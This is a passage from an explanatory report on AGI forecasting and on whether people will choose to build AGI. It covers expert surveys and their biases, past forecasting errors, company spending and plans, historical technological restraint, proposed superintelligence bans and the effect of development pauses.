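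The institute also asked for dates, on the assumption that the panel does come to agree by 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the overall chance for a given year, someone with these views has to multiply by 80%:

chance by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

chance by 2065 = 80% × 75% = 60%

She would therefore reach even odds in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 date the institute reports. This is only approximate, because the medians come from different people.

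The panel's 80% also makes disasters a less likely explanation for the gap between tasks and occupations, because it leaves only 20% for all obstacles combined. Disruption alone would have to account for 44% to explain the gap.

One weakness is that the question concerns what the panelists will agree on. Someone who gave AGI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and an 89% chance of then being recognised by a majority, would also answer 80%. The panel could also declare AGI too early. The institute's first report on the panel presented predictions about how panelists would later vote as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

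### Doubts about present methods

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It found that 76% considered scaling up current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one way of reaching AGI, so the result doesn't show that experts don't believe in AGI, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

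In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Only 3.9%, or four people, said that AGI cannot be built, so most of those who think a breakthrough is needed evidently think one is possible.

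The poll was small and its respondents may not be typical. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who think AGI is impossible could be from about 1% to 10%. Another 22.3% said that AGI already exists, defined as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The two surveys also can't show whether confidence in current methods has grown, because "current approaches" meant something different before reasoning models became common.

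### Seventy years of dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Both were among the leading experts on AI at the time, and their dates were wrong by decades.

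In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Their second finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. It had suggested that expertise didn't improve the predictions, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The mistake doesn't affect the first finding.

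The collection is also limited to predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects AGI in 300 years, or never, has less reason to write about it. The collection therefore shows that enthusiasts' dates were poor, but it is weaker evidence of what the whole field believed.

### When experts expected too little

More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the institute's posts (2025).

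In 2026, AI systems came close to the panel's year-end forecast for METR's time horizons within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that an AI system could complete with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

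Mathematics provided a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Alpöge announced his proof with Claude about a year later. If the 60% were spread over fifteen years with the same chance each year, that chance would be:

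1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%

The occurrence of an event with a 6% chance does not refute a forecast, but experts had made a similar mistake before. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or produce publishable theorems.

These cases don't show that experts are too cautious about AGI in general. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they ask about contests, benchmarks and famous problems, where AI has improved fastest, and not about skills that are hard to score, such as running a clinic well. Experts have also been too optimistic about some tasks. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15 of them.

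Some forecasters have moved their predicted dates both later and earlier within two years. The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for a scenario called *AI 2027*, then moved its dates later. Its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Who answers the surveys

When 85% to 90% of the people invited don't reply, those who do may not be representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent such bias by paying respondents and saying little about the topic in the invitation. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when AI will surpass humans.

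That last figure suggests that enthusiasts did not skew the survey, but also that most of the answers came from people who had never examined the question closely. Their forecasts may be poor, because an expert in making image classifiers faster need not know much about brains, evolution or the chance of a world war.

Forecasts also vary with where respondents studied. In every round up to 2023, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In 2016, the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. Both groups read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so much of the difference must come from something other than evidence about AI.

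Career choice also weakens expert opinion as evidence that AGI will ever be built. People who think machines will never match humans have less reason to go into AI, so most people in the field would probably believe AGI is achievable even if it weren't. This effect is weaker today than in 1956, because most people now enter AI to work on practical products.

### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies usually give earlier dates than anyone else. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

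Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models, so they may know things that other experts don't. But they also need to attract investors and recruits. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing".

Forecasts by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, show how hard it is to separate an expert's knowledge from his interests. In 2015 he said that any AI worth worrying about was decades away. In 2023 he thought AGI might be only a few years off, perhaps within a decade. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, and in May just after 2030. He may have wanted to calm the public in 2015 and impress investors later. His later dates could also reflect what AI models could do by then, since people with nothing to sell moved in the same direction. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median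 date for AGI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Either way, an outsider who can already see the models' results learns little more from his opinion.

### No track record to check

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no such set. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

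The RAND review also reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The review summarises other people's work and contains no new data. Language models wrote most of its first drafts, and the RAND researchers had to remove invented citations and other errors. But its point about calibration is easy to confirm, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reaches a similar conclusion. It compares five kinds of experts, finds that all of them have moved their forecasts earlier, and judges none of them especially reliable.

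Formal models give widely different dates. Grace and colleagues list several, with medians ranging from 2052 for Cotra's biological anchors model to after 3000 for a model based on counting scientific insights.

### How much agreement adds

Large surveys are persuasive because independent errors tend to cancel. If one person guesses too high and another too low, their average is better than either guess. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel, however many people answer. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, an average of n opinions is worth this many independent ones:

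independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between respondents is only 0.1, a survey of 2,778 people is equivalent to about ten independent opinions. The correlation could easily be higher, because researchers use the same models, read the same papers and talk to one another. At 0.3, the survey would be equivalent to just over three.

Expert opinion also overlaps with the other evidence. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, apparently mainly because researchers had seen what ChatGPT and its rivals could do. Counting both those systems and the change in forecasts as separate evidence would therefore largely count the same progress twice.

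Experts can add skill in interpreting results and knowledge that the public lacks. Their recent record only modestly supports the claim that they have this skill. The knowledge belongs mostly to people inside the leading companies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest survey under-represents these people because their companies now publish less. A reader who has studied the evidence directly should therefore adjust her view only slightly for what experts believe. For someone who hasn't, the panel's 80% is a reasonable starting estimate, though not one to raise much, since a handful of experts answer "never".

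## Whether people will build it if they can

A forecast that AGI will exist by 2100 is partly a forecast about what people will choose to do. Even if engineers find a way to build AGI, it will be built only if someone wants to build it and isn't permanently prevented from doing so.

### The incentive argument

AI Impacts argues that people will build superhuman AI if they can:

- Superhuman AI could do most human work better or more cheaply, so it would be worth at least as much as the global labour market.
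- Its creators could keep a substantial part of that value, as software companies do, so they have large incentives to create it.
- If a machine is feasible and the rewards are large, someone will probably create it.

According to AI Impacts, the second step is the uncertain one. Building the technology could bring legal or social penalties, and a technology can be worth a great deal to the world but little to the people who would have to pay for it.

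A great deal of money is at stake. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and roughly half normally goes to workers. Anthropic's prospectus values the work of knowledge workers alone at more than $40 trillion a year. As Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains, a figure like this describes a possible market, not expected sales. If several companies sold equally good systems, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and customers would keep most of the gain. But even 1% of $40 trillion is $400 billion a year, about six times Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

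Specialised AI could weaken the incentive to build AGI. The online essay Keep The Future Human points out that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow, and that narrow tools can speed up other technologies without AGI. A company that can sell an AI that designs drugs better than humans do has less reason to build one that does everything. However, if narrow tools did 95% of knowledge work, the remaining 5% would still be worth $2 trillion a year. Developers have also found it convenient to sell one general model for many uses, including ones they never thought of.

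Money isn't the only motive for building AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives as one reason for continuing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that feared a rival's AGI might pay for its own even if it expected no profit.

### What companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their full-year plans at $720–740 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026.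 The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, though weakness in Google's search business contributed.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.59 billion in 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but most of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) adds that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The 2026 results are interim figures, which companies normally publish without an audit.

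Investment in AI is good evidence that people will try to build AGI, but poor evidence that they'll succeed. A data centre can earn money from chatbots and programming tools whether or not AGI is achievable, so investors might well spend similar sums in either case. Companies also invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s, shortly before that market collapsed. More spending raises the chance of success if present methods can lead to AGI, but if they can't, most of it will pay for larger versions of systems that fall short.

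Companies' plans are more direct evidence of intent than their budgets, since spending on a data centre doesn't show whether it is meant for AGI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as basing the core of Anthropic's business on AI that improves AI, and as including a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan is trying to automate some of the hardest cognitive work.

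### Technologies that people held back

People don't build everything that would pay. AI Impacts collects cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, and defines them in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology, but gave it up because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three it has investigated:

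| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
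| Vaccine challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers) | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards had lopsided incentives |

These cases show that a large reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue it, but not how often people hold back, because AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the cases where people went ahead. Geoengineering is also a poor comparison for AGI, because a company can easily charge for the use of a model, but nobody could charge the whole world for a cooler climate.

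Restraint also didn't stop everyone from using these technologies. Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power, but France and China kept building reactors. In 2021, after the first vaccines were in use, British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus. One exception would be enough for AGI, because the claim that humans will eventually build it comes true the first time anyone does.

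Human reproductive cloning is a better example of lasting worldwide restraint. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible. Dozens of countries forbid it, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. But Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, which makes the risk to a child obvious, and few people want a clone.

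The ban on editing the genes of future children looked similar until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Nearly all his colleagues condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Almost everyone still follows the rule, but it failed by the standard that matters for AGI, which is whether anyone breaks it.

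Biological weapons are an even less reassuring precedent. Countries had already built them when an international treaty banned them in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from one of its military sites and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found the real cause. It probably did help make these weapons rare and shameful, but an equally effective ban on AGI would not have prevented people from building it.

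### Whether AI resembles those cases

Restraint seems to last longest when breaking it would bring little advantage. An infertile couple usually has ways to become parents other than cloning. An army with nuclear weapons has little need for anthrax, which can drift back onto its own soldiers. AGI would give its owner a far greater commercial and military advantage.

AI also brings gains sooner than nuclear power does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a developer can train and release a system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so governments will find it harder to win support for strict rules. The commenter leaves open whether accidents could turn the public against AI, as they did with nuclear power in some countries.

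AGI is also harder to define than a clone. Developers improve their models a little at a time, and people already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. A ban on AGI would therefore have to rely on a measurable substitute, such as the amount of computation used in training, and developers would have reason to stay just below the limit.

AI may be easier to restrain in two respects, though. The largest training runs need chips that only a few factories can make and data centres that satellites can photograph, whereas a biological weapons laboratory fits inside an ordinary building. AGI might also endanger the people who build it, and people are usually more careful about harms to themselves than about harms to others, which are the subject of AI Impacts' collection. But this danger will stop builders only if they believe it is real and don't expect someone less careful to go ahead anyway.

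### What would stop AGI for good

A worldwide ban could stop people from building AGI, but it would have to cover every country capable of building it, detect secret projects and survive every change of government. It would also need to become stricter over time. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today will take fewer than 10^25 in just over four years, and a fixed limit of 10^25 would no longer prevent anyone from training it.

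Even a strong ban may not last long enough to be permanent. Suppose it has a 2% chance of collapsing each year:

chance that it lasts 50 years = 0.98^50 ≈ 36%

chance that it lasts 200 years = 0.98^200 ≈ 2%

A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would last about 50 years on average. That would be an extraordinary diplomatic achievement, but it would only delay AGI. A ban could prevent AGI forever only if its yearly risk of collapse kept shrinking towards zero. That could happen if people came to regard AGI as they now regard slavery, or if a world government had overwhelming powers of surveillance.

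A catastrophe could also prevent AGI, but only by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors permanently unable to rebuild an industrial society. If they could recover within a few thousand years, their descendants could try again. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including a one-in-ten chance of one caused by AI. Most of the AI risk doesn't count as a way AGI could be prevented, since a machine capable of ending civilisation would probably be AGI already. The other causes add up to about one in fifteen. These estimates are one person's judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions of civilisation to check them against.

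A permanent loss of interest is the least likely reason that humans would never build AGI. AI research lost much of its funding twice, and each time the money returned. The cost of trying would also have to stay high enough to deter enthusiasts. If computing per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,400 in thirty years. The trend may well slow before then, but even much slower growth would eventually make such a run affordable for a university department. Everyone who could afford it would then have to stay uninterested forever, even after reading why earlier generations wanted to build AGI.

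### Calls for restraint in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The prohibition would apply to AI that outperforms all humans, so an AGI that merely matched them might be legal. But enforcing it would probably mean stopping development somewhat short of superintelligence, which could delay AGI too.

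US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a stricter bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill would also halt the training of systems above 10^25 operations until a review process was in place, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about fifty times that many operations. The Senate bill and its House companion are still in committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

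Democrats won both chambers in November, so supporters of a new bill may find it easier to get a hearing. But President Trump could veto it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Voters also approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but mostly because of worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results give little indication of how they would vote on a ban.

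The companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said this was to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. He would extend the delay if progress was too slow, though smaller-scale research has continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

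Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pause. The company set both the original date and the new one, and it decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic had also mentioned it in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But investors didn't seem to think the delay would cost much. The shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

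Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits on the whole industry, but neither proposes giving up AGI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. He wants laws that would slow development, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI proposes a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, which developers could raise as safety measures improve. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). This is the closest a leading developer has come to offering permanent restraint, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether control is possible.

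Governments have so far agreed on much less than a ban. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI's risks. He said the aim was not "to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That same month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their meeting included it. Protesters had asked them for a treaty banning superintelligence. At the rally, one protester, former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said that if one company or country stopped alone, its rivals would take the lead, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*.

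### How much a pause changes

The gap between competitors roughly shows how long a single company or country could delay AGI by giving up. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic stopped forever, a rival could take its place within months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers might need another year, or longer if much of their progress depends on American work.

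A pause that everyone observed would delay AGI by about its own length, but would hardly affect whether AGI is ever built. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone eventually builds it if nobody pauses. Suppose also that the combined chance of a permanent ban, a final catastrophe or any other defeater is 0.1% a year. A pause gives these events more time to happen first:

chance of AGI after a pause = 90% × 0.999^(years of pause)

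If humans have a 90% chance of eventually building AGI, and each year of a pause carries a 0.1% risk of an event that permanently prevents it, then a six-week pause lowers the chance to 89.99%, a ten-year pause to 89.1% and a hundred-year pause to about 81%. The 0.1% is an invented figure, but with any small yearly risk, a short pause barely changes the chance.

A pause could have a larger effect by changing the risks. Developers might use the time to make AI safer, which would reduce the chance of a catastrophe and so make it more likely that humans eventually build AGI. Or people might get used to living without more powerful AI and decide never to resume development. Neither the six-week delay nor the laws that Amodei proposes would commit anyone to a permanent pause.
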